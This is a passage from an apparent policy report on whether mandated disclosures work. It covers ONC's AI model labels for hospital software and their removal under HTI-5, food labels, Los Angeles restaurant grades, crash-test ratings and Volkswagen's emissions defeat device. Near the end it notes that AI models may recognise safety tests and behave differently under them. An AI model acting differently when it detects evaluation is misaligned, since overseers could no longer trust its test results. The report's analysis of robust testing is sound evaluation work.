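When ONC proposed removing the labels in December 2025, it said it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited any item. It also said it knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on its own patients, because of a label. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that the labels would save up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone, because better-informed hospitals would choose alerts that caught more cases. It now concluded that these benefits were not appearing.

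That is weak evidence that the labels failed. ONC made the proposal less than a year after the labels became compulsory and cited no study of their effects. Its account of clinicians' behaviour came from the software companies, which reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. The companies may well be right, but they paid for the labels and wanted ONC to remove them.

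No published study appears to have measured how often hospital staff opened the labels, how many items companies marked as unavailable, or whether the labels changed what hospitals bought. The labels' effect on local testing is also unknown. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures predate the labels and serve as a baseline. Even if later surveys show more testing, they cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of growing concern about AI in general.

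The number of clinicians who open a label is also a poor measure of its value. A hospital might choose a sepsis alert only once in several years. If three committee members read the label before that decision, they could affect the care of thousands of patients, even if no doctor ever opened it. ONC (2024) explained in its guidance that hospitals could restrict the labels to selected staff, so some doctors may never have had access.

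### The arguments over removal

ONC's proposal gave other reasons besides the lack of readers. The requirement applied to companies with certified software, but not to the many other technology firms that sell similar AI to hospitals. The EHR Association, which represents health record software companies, had told ONC that this was unacceptable. The complaint is fair, but it is also an argument for extending the labels to all vendors. ONC said it had tried to encourage consistent rules for similar products but had limited legal powers.

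Software companies also told ONC that the requirements were expensive and held back innovation. In January 2025, President Trump had ordered agencies to review actions taken under President Biden's order on AI and to change any that hindered American dominance in AI. ONC had proposed the labels six months before Biden's order, but acknowledged that the labels and the order had much the same aims.

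Most public comments on the labels opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay on the final rule. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, safety and AI oversight, rather than clinicians at the bedside. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the label to a nutrition label that covers a tool's intended patients, known risks, training data and external validation.

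*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that critics also warned HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for clinical AI inside certified health records. The article argues that regulators misread the problem by treating transparency as paperwork that costs more than it is worth.

ONC changed other parts of HTI-5 in response to objections. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and it kept basic privacy and security requirements that it had planned to drop. But it did not change its plans for the AI labels. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes the labels, the duty to keep them up to date, and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the government's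 estimate of savings from the whole rule, not from removing the labels alone.

In its statement on the final rule, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, and did not mention the labels.

### Where the requirement stands

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final text of HTI-5, takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few changes that take effect on 1 January 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, confirms that the main effective date is 28 December 2026. In early December, the label requirement is still formally in force, but companies have little reason to improve labels that will be optional within weeks.

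ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. However, Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use characteristics such as race, sex or age. The label gave hospitals this information. Without it, a hospital has to ask the software company, which may not give a useful answer.

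### Contracts and records of use

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into purchase agreements and to require a new description with every model update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who knows which items to ask for. A federal requirement helped small hospitals most because they did not have to negotiate.

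The essay also advises hospitals to record how often staff override an AI tool. It gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

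The HTI-1 label would not have revealed this problem in advance, because the figure comes from watching the system in use. The label also might not have revealed another concern, that the pilot's vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests. The essay suggests it would have, but the label's funding item covered only who paid for a tool's development, so a vendor could have completed it truthfully without mentioning those payments.

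### The Coalition for Health AI's model card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospital groups and technology companies, released a draft of a voluntary model card for health AI in late 2024. CHAI designed the card so that a developer could use one document to inform customers and meet the federal requirement under HTI-1.

CHAI's card covers most of the subjects on the federal list. A developer describes the tool's purpose, intended users and patients, known risks, training data, funding, efforts to reduce bias, and plans for maintenance. The card also has fields for the tool's regulatory status, its security practices and any foundation model it uses.

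It groups test results under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each, the developer gives a result, explains what it means and describes the data behind it. The committee considering the sepsis alert could therefore see that a figure of 80% on its own was incomplete. But the developer still chooses which measure to report, as under HTI-1.

Any developer can use CHAI's card, including the makers of separately sold tools, for which HTI-1 allowed software companies to leave the fields blank. Like the original model card, it is a self-declaration, and there appears to be no published study of whether it has changed what hospitals buy or test. Under HTI-5, developers will no longer need the information for certification, so the card's use will depend more on hospitals that refuse to buy a tool without one.

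## Food labels and restaurant grades: whether disclosure changed behaviour

Researchers have measured the effects of food labels and restaurant hygiene grades far more often than the effects of any AI disclosure. Food labels have modestly changed what people eat, and manufacturers have removed a large share of the trans fat from their products. In Los Angeles, hygiene grades changed where people spent their money, but later scrutiny has weakened the best-known evidence that the grades prevented illness.

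### The nutrition panel

Most packaged food in the United States has carried a standard Nutrition Facts panel since 1994. It gives the serving size, the calories per serving and the amounts of nutrients such as fat, sodium, sugar and protein. For many nutrients it also gives the percentage of the recommended daily amount or limit in one serving, so a shopper can see that 460 milligrams of sodium is 20% of a day's limit.

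The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the label's format, its units and the rules for serving sizes and rounding, and manufacturers work out the figures. The FDA does not approve labels in advance, but it can buy products and test them. Because every manufacturer reports the same quantities in the same units, a shopper can easily compare two brands of cracker. By contrast, the developers of two sepsis alerts could both meet HTI-1's requirements while reporting different measures of accuracy.

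The rounding rules matter for trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. Manufacturers made an artificial form of it, which is cheap and keeps well, by treating vegetable oil with hydrogen. The FDA added trans fat to the panel in 2006, but less than half a gram per serving counts as zero. A biscuit with 0.4 grams per serving is therefore labelled "0 g", and someone who eats three servings gets 1.2 grams.

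### What people ate and what manufacturers changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) combined 60 studies with 2 million observations from 11 countries. The studies tested many kinds of label, including calorie counts on menus and claims such as "low-sodium", so the results do not isolate the effect of the nutrition panel.

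| What changed | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options people consumed | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
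| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

A 6.6% reduction in a 600-calorie meal is about 40 calories. *Front and center* (2018), a summary by Tufts University, which led the work, notes that restaurant studies often covered only a single meal. Diners who ordered a lighter lunch may have eaten more in the evening. Many of the studies were not randomised, and too few measured obesity or similar outcomes to show whether labels made anyone healthier. Labels had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate.

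The reduction in trans fat is much larger, but it is based on only three results. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, noted that trans fat and sodium are both additives, which manufacturers may find easier to change than the fat or calories naturally present in food. A bakery can switch to a different oil without most customers noticing. The researchers found no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in products, though few studies had measured these.

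Manufacturers also faced pressures other than labels. Denmark limited trans fat in 2003, New York City restricted it in restaurants from 2007, and its dangers were widely publicised. Hendry, Almíron-Roig and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of legal limits and compulsory labels, and concluded that both can reduce trans fat and appear to encourage manufacturers to change their recipes. This suggests that labels had some effect, but does not show how much of the 64% they caused.

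### Labels on the front of the pack

Several countries now use a simpler label on the front of the pack. British "traffic light" labels mark the levels of fat, sugar and salt in red, amber or green. In Chile, products high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories carry a black warning.

Song and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, reviewed 156 studies, 101 of them randomised trials. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two labels that have never been tested against each other if each has been tested against the same alternative, such as no label. Traffic-light labels multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and nutrient warnings by 3.6. If half of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, 60% would do so with traffic lights and 78% with warnings.

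Shangguan and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent difference between types of label, possibly because they searched for studies in 2014, two years before Chile introduced its warnings.

It is unclear how long the effects last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, used Song and colleagues' estimates that shoppers buy 6.5% fewer calories in packaged food with traffic-light labels and 12.9% fewer with warning labels. The modellers had to assume that these reductions would continue unchanged for years because they lacked evidence. Shoppers might stop noticing a warning once it appears on half the products in the shop.

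### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county decided that restaurants should display their hygiene grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

County inspectors already visited restaurants about twice a year without warning. Each restaurant starts with 100 points and loses a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A card, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its score. The card goes in the window, where customers see it just before deciding whether to eat there.

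Each of the county's 88 cities could choose whether to require restaurants to display their grades. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in places that required it.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the results and reported three effects:

- **Inspection scores rose.** Compulsory cards raised scores by an average of 4.4 points. The county had also changed its scoring rules twice, and Jin and Leslie tried to exclude the effects of those changes.
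- **Customers responded.** Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C.
- **Fewer people went to hospital.** Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

The third effect, a fall in hospital admissions, made the study famous because more generous inspectors could have raised the scores but would not have reduced admissions. Fung and colleagues based their high rating of restaurant grades on the evidence from Los Angeles. Nearly 30 places around the world, including New York, have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared.

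### How the hospital study worked

Jin and Leslie used two comparisons, rather than just comparing admissions before and after January 1998, because illness might have fallen for other reasons.

The first comparison was with the rest of California. In 1998, food-related hospital admissions fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state. Anything that affected all of California equally, such as a cool summer, should have changed both figures, so the gap between them is a better estimate of the grade cards' effect than the fall in Los Angeles alone. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

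The second comparison was with digestive illnesses that do not come from food, such as ulcers. Admissions for these illnesses rose by 2.9%, but they should have fallen too if Los Angeles hospitals had started admitting fewer patients overall.

The method assumes that, without the cards, food-related admissions in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state. Jin and Leslie had hospital data only from 1995 to 1999, so they could check for different trends in only the three years before the cards.

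### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader planned to measure hospital admissions in a randomised trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle. They found that admissions varied too much from year to year to detect even a 20% fall reliably, which made them wonder why the Los Angeles study had succeeded (*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019).

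They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, reports of food-related illness from 1990 and reports of salmonella from 1964. The longer records showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history before restaurants began displaying grade cards. The outbreak appeared to come mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch, and northern counties were largely unaffected. Illness peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began, and then fell as egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures.

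Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella cases fell at least as sharply:

| Year | Los Angeles, cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Comparing Los Angeles with the whole state therefore mixed the effect of the cards with the end of a regional outbreak. To confirm this, Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998. The model showed a drop of about a quarter in food-related admissions, close to its estimate for Los Angeles using Ho and colleagues' data.

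The original model also wrongly used a single trend for food-related and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles, while allowing separate trends within it. Ho and colleagues found that food-related admissions had fallen by roughly 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions had risen by 8% or 9% in both. The single trend averaged the fall and the rise outside Los Angeles into a nearly flat line, which made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional and led to an estimate that the cards had reduced admissions by about 24%. With separate trends in both places, the effect disappeared.

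In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene there too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argued that grading was unlikely to have immediately reduced illness across ten counties covering 55,000 square miles. Inspectors needed months to issue cards to more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually. But the apparent effect was equally large throughout Southern California within three months. Any spillover into neighbouring counties would also undermine the original study, which used those counties as part of its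 comparison.

The outbreak is the better explanation, because it accounts for both where and when illness fell. But grades could still prevent some illness. Los Angeles had only about 300 to 400 food-related admissions a year by Jin and Leslie's count, so one outbreak could hide a real improvement. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better study designs could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still stand.

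### Generous and inconsistent inspectors

Without the hospital result, it is harder to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grew from 58% when the programme began to 83% in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Jin and Leslie had already found that, once the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. They thought the more likely explanation was that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, though some owners may have cleaned just enough to reach 90.

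In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grade gave customers almost no information. New York's grades varied more, but a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections, so a diner might have gained nothing by choosing an A over a B. Ho also found no discernible fall in food-related illness after New York introduced letter grades in 2010.

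Grading in New York also diverted inspectors' time from more dangerous kitchens to disputes over grades. Restaurants knew roughly when to expect a second inspection, often within a month, and could clean up just for that visit. To reduce these problems, Ho recommended making inspections less predictable and raising the threshold for an A where nearly every restaurant gets one.

### The case against mandated disclosure

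The best-known general argument against compulsory disclosure comes from the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that it usually fails to inform people or improve their decisions. They attribute this to the politics that make such rules attractive to lawmakers, the incentives of the companies that must disclose and, above all, people's limited ability to use what they receive. A person who buys a phone, opens a bank account and visits a doctor in the same week could receive hundreds of pages and would be sensible to skip most of them. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) goes further, stating that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

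In 2011, Ben-Shahar and Schneider treated restaurant grades as a promising exception because they were simple. They later doubted the reported 20% fall in illness, five years before the reanalysis.

The evidence on food and restaurants suggests that people respond to some disclosures. Los Angeles diners began to respond to hygiene once restaurants displayed their inspection results in the window. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores beside restaurants' listings. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

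Food labels and restaurant grades are very short disclosures about a decision people are already making, so they are not evidence that people would read a long document. Even a short label may go unread by the people who could benefit most. *Who Reads Food Labels?* describes research in which people who ate more fat were less likely to look for the fat content on labels.

### Why manufacturers may respond when few buyers read

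The main reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that a disclosure can help people who never look at it. Suppose a company sells a million boxes of crackers a year and makes 50 cents on each. If 3% of its customers read the trans fat line and switch to another brand, the company loses $15,000 a year in profit. If an oil without trans fat costs $10,000 more a year, the company should change its recipe, and the other 97% of its customers also get crackers without trans fat. If the oil costs $50,000 more, the company should keep the old recipe and accept the lost sales.

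The example may explain why manufacturers removed so much trans fat but did not significantly reduce calories, which are much harder to remove from a cracker. Companies may also respond before customers or journalists react, simply because they expect a reaction, as with the energy labels described earlier. The sodium results fit this reply too. World Obesity's *A Meta Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* found that manufacturers reduced the sodium in their products, although labels did not significantly change how much sodium people consumed. These results therefore provide no clear evidence that the recipe changes improved people's diets.

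The reply works best when the disclosed figure closely matches what people care about. A cracker with less trans fat is healthier in that respect whatever the company's motives, although rounding on the label can hide small amounts. A higher restaurant grade may reflect a cleaner kitchen or a more lenient inspector. Grades therefore avoided the problem of unread disclosures, but customers and restaurants were responding to a measure that was not always reliable.

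Leslie also doubted that the Los Angeles result would carry over to every product. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that health insurers might work towards a good grade even if its criteria were wrong for them. Like Fung and colleagues, Leslie thought a single grade worked less well when customers wanted different things.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that policymakers should ask which problems need regulation and what kind would help. The United States eventually regulated trans fat directly. In 2015, the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were no longer generally recognised as safe, and manufacturers had to stop most uses by 2018. Labelling alone had not removed all trans fat, but it had given manufacturers a reason to look for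 substitutes for years, which probably made the ban easier to introduce.

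## Crash-test ratings: what a shared measure achieved and how makers adapted to it

Several organisations crash new cars under fixed conditions and publish the results as ratings. The US programme began in 1978, and cars have since performed much better in its tests. Drivers of cars with good scores have also been less likely to die in real collisions. But when one test covered only the driver's side, some makers strengthened only that side. Volkswagen went further with emissions tests, programming diesel cars to recognise when a laboratory was testing them.

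### How a car gets its stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, runs the US programme. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) sets out the rating method that the agency introduced with 2011 models. In the frontal test, a cable pulls the car into a rigid wall at 35 mph. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat and one the size of a small woman sits beside it, both wearing seat belts.

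Sensors record the forces on each dummy, and formulas called risk curves convert the readings into probabilities of injury. Researchers derived these curves from laboratory tests on human bodies, animals and dummies, and from records of real crashes. The table applies the curves to the driver of an imaginary car. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value.

| Body part | Measurement | Risk curve | Reading | Probability of injury |
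|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | HIC, which reflects the force on the head over time | Φ[(ln HIC − 7.45231) / 0.73998] | 300 | 0.9% |
| Neck | Nij, which combines pulling or pushing with bending | 1 / (1 + e^(3.227 − 1.969 × Nij)) | 0.35 | 7.3% |
| Chest | D, the compression in millimetres | 1 / (1 + e^(10.546 − 1.568 × D^0.4612)) | 25 | 2.6% |
| Thigh | F, the force in kilonewtons | 1 / (1 + e^(5.7949 − 0.5196 × F)) | 3 | 1.4% |

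For the head, the natural logarithm of 300 is 5.704. Subtracting 7.452 and dividing by 0.740 gives −2.36, and about 0.9% of the standard bell curve lies below that value.

NHTSA then calculates the chance of at least one of these injuries. It treats them as independent, so it multiplies the chances of avoiding each one: 0.991 × 0.927 × 0.974 × 0.986 = 0.882. The driver's risk is the remaining 11.8%. Independence is a simplification, because a crash that breaks someone's ribs is also more likely to hurt their neck.

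| Stars | Probability of serious injury |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below 10% |
| 4 | 10% to just under 15% |
| 3 | 15% to just under 20% |
| 2 | 20% to just under 40% |
| 1 | 40% or more |

The imaginary car gets four stars for its driver. If its maker changed the belt and airbag so that the neck reading fell to 0.25 and the chest compression to 18 millimetres, the risk would fall to 9.2% and the car would get five stars.

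The border between three and four stars is a 15% risk, the average for drivers in 2008 car models. NHTSA keeps this baseline fixed so that people can compare ratings from different years, whereas AILuminate's reference rate moves as AI models improve. The cut-offs are much stricter than the law. A car that met the legal limits with a 20% margin would have a risk of about 52% and get one star.

The overall rating combines the frontal, side and rollover results, weighted 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. In the frontal test, the car hits a rigid wall, which is like hitting an identical car head-on. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, therefore warns that buyers can compare frontal ratings only between cars of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other. A four-star small car may protect its driver less well than a three-star pickup truck if the two collide.

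NHTSA buys the cars from ordinary dealers and pays contractors to crash them. In 2008 it considered letting makers run the tests and publish their own star ratings, but decided against it. A maker could have run several tests and reported only the best, or picked a car that was not typical of those on sale. AI companies that report their own test results have the same opportunities.

### From injury figures to stars

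In 1972, Congress called for public information on how well cars protect their occupants, and NHTSA ran the resulting programme's first crash tests in 1978. At first it published the injury readings themselves, which meant little to most buyers. Congressional committees asked for something clearer, and NHTSA introduced star ratings for 1994 models. It added side tests for 1997 models and rollover ratings for 2001 models. Since September 2007, makers have had to print the ratings on new cars' price stickers, so buyers can see them in the showroom.

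Star ratings did not suit every kind of information. In 2008, NHTSA asked focus groups of car buyers how to present technologies that help prevent crashes, such as lane-departure warnings. Participants found stars and letter grades for these features very hard to understand, even with a key, and preferred a simple list. NHTSA decided to state only whether each feature was standard or optional.

### Whether the scores predict deaths

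A car's death rate is a poor measure of how well it protects people. In the late 1980s, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths per million registered cars a year and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, mostly because of who drove them and how. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's death rate was about a third higher even after adjusting for the car's size and the drivers' age and sex.

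Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying cars that had crashed into each other. Once two cars meet head-on, it hardly matters which driver was more careful beforehand. Kahane, who worked at NHTSA, found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and both cars matched models the agency had tested. He then calculated how many driver deaths to expect in each group of cars, given the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex.

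In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded more than 56 g of chest deceleration in its test and the other had recorded 56 g or less:

| Chest result in the test | Expected driver deaths | Actual driver deaths | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 56 g | 68.2 | 80 | 1.17 |
| 56 g or less | 77.6 | 74 | 0.95 |

Drivers of the cars with the better chest result had a 19% lower risk of death (0.95 / 1.17 ≈ 0.81). With a score that combined head, chest and leg readings, the risk was 20–25% lower in the better car when the two cars weighed the same. This is strong evidence that the test measured real differences in how well cars protected their drivers, especially as most of the collisions did not closely resemble the test.

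The evidence that the ratings saved lives is weaker. Between the 1979–82 and 1987–91 models, the risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 24% as test scores improved, but the law had also begun to require automatic protection, such as airbags. Kahane also found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptionally good scores and cars with average ones. Buyers could therefore use the scores more reliably to avoid poor cars than to choose the best.

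*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) later found a similar but less regular pattern for a different test, run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers. Drivers of better-rated vehicles generally had a lower risk of death, but the relationship varied between groups of vehicles and was not always statistically significant. Death rates for the two middle ratings did not always fall between those for the best and the worst.

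### The side that nobody tested

In a small-overlap crash, only the front corner of a car hits another vehicle or an object such as a tree. In 2012, IIHS began rating how well cars protected drivers in these crashes, and makers greatly improved protection on the driver's side, according to FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs* (2018).

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes what happened when the institute ran the same kind of crash on the other side. It chose seven small SUVs that all had the top rating, "good", for the driver's side, and crashed them at 40 mph on the passenger's side. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists the results:

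| Passenger-side result | Models |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

A buyer could not have known from the seven identical ratings that six of the cars protected the passenger less well than the driver. The driver-side ratings were still accurate, and drivers had gained real protection. The results also do not show that the passenger's side had become weaker than before 2012.

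IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017. None of the midsize cars in the first round had a marginal or poor structure, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). In April 2018, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs had earned a good rating, compared with one of seven in 2016. By then, cars needed at least an acceptable passenger-side result to win the institute's highest award. These are small groups of different models, but the results suggest that makers extended the protection to the passenger's side once it affected ratings and awards.

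Some makers had not yet reinforced the passenger's side. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that the Ford Escape received a poor rating. Ford had reinforced only the driver's side for the 2017 model year.

NHTSA had anticipated this kind of response. In 2008, General Motors proposed giving the driver's result more weight than the passengers' because passenger seats are often empty. NHTSA chose equal weights for the front seats in the frontal test, and for front and rear in the side test, because it feared that makers would otherwise neglect some seats. However, when GAO reviewed the programme in 2005, NHTSA's side test struck only the driver's side.

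### When nearly every car gets top marks

Fewer than 30% of the 1979 models that NHTSA tested would have received four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test, compared with 98% of the 2007 models. GAO had already warned that buyers could see little difference between cars and that makers had little reason to improve them further.

Car ratings and restaurant grades both came to cluster near the top, but the rise in car ratings is better evidence that the product changed, because a crash-test dummy's readings leave less room for leniency than an inspector's judgement. When NHTSA applied its newer risk curves to old test data, it found that the average driver's injury risk had fallen from 30% for 1995 models to 15% for 2008 models.

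NHTSA responded to the crowding with the stricter method described above, which added neck and thigh injuries, the smaller dummy and a side crash into a pole. Makers adapted again. *US Side NCAP Rating Trends Since 2011*, a Toyota study by Buck, Hallman and Ham, found that average side-impact risk scores improved between the 2011 and 2015 models.

The same thing happened at IIHS. *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that all 18 midsize SUVs and all 20 small SUVs in one round had good ratings in the original IIHS side test, but six of the midsize SUVs were only marginal in the new one.

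Euro NCAP, the European programme, deals with crowding by revising its tests on a schedule. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that the 2026 revision would be its largest since it introduced an overall rating in 2009, and that further updates would follow every three years. The new rating has four parts, which follow the course of a crash:

- **Safe driving:** helping the driver to stay attentive and keep to the speed limit.
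- **Crash avoidance:** preventing a collision or making it less severe.
- **Crash protection:** protecting people during the impact.
- **Post-crash safety:** helping rescuers to find people and get them out.

*Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that the 2026 crash tests cover a wider range of body sizes, ages and sexes, which makes it harder for a maker to design for a single dummy. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* notes that even before 2026, a car needed a minimum score in every area to get five stars. AILuminate's overall grade doesn't require a minimum score for each hazard.

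Frequent revision of the tests makes ratings harder for buyers to compare. A European rating normally remains valid for six or seven years, so two cars with five stars may have passed quite different tests, and buyers have to check the year of each rating as well as the stars.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A car's structure cannot change when a crash test begins, but software can change how a car behaves during a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health. Yacobucci (2015), of the Congressional Research Service, put the number of affected American cars at nearly half a million.

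The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the research that exposed the problem. It wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions, and was not looking for cheating (Thiruvengadam, 2019). It paid a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* says that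 two of the three cars were also tested at the California regulator's laboratory.

The road results did not establish why emissions were high. A fault or unusual driving conditions could also have been the cause. In December 2014, seven months after the researchers delivered their report, Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall. The regulators kept investigating, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted to the California regulator that they had used a "defeat device".

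The EPA then told all carmakers that it would add checks for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). A European Commission working group was already preparing to make road measurements part of the approval a car needs before it goes on sale. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, using data largely from members of that group.

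Road measurements help because conditions vary, so software cannot rely on the fixed pattern of a laboratory test to detect that it is being tested. The same reasoning applies to AI models that recognise safety tests, even if nobody programmed them to. Road testing also matters more for car safety ratings as they cover more software. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* (2026) reports that Euro NCAP will now check, on real roads as well as on a test track, whether cars show drivers the correct speed limit.

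### What made a shared measure possible

NHTSA could set meaningful cut-offs because researchers knew roughly what a given force does to a human body. Doing the same for another product depends on whether anyone can convert a test result into a probability of harm. Researchers can do this for a chest compression of 25 millimetres but not for a restaurant hygiene score of 90, because nobody knows how many diners will fall ill at a restaurant with that score. Even for cars, the knowledge is incomplete. Kahane could not fully explain why the force on a dummy's thighs predicted deaths, since leg injuries alone are seldom fatal. NHTSA also found that smaller belted front passengers had a 33% higher risk of injury than medium-sized ones, so a rating based only on an average man would have misled many people.

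The product must also stay much the same after the test. A car's structure often remains unchanged for several years, so NHTSA can carry a rating over to later models. In 2004 it ran only 85 crash tests, yet its crash ratings covered about 85% of new vehicles sold. A buyer of another product should check whether the version on sale is the one that was tested, and whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesels were not changed after they left the factory, but they behaved differently on the road than in emissions tests.

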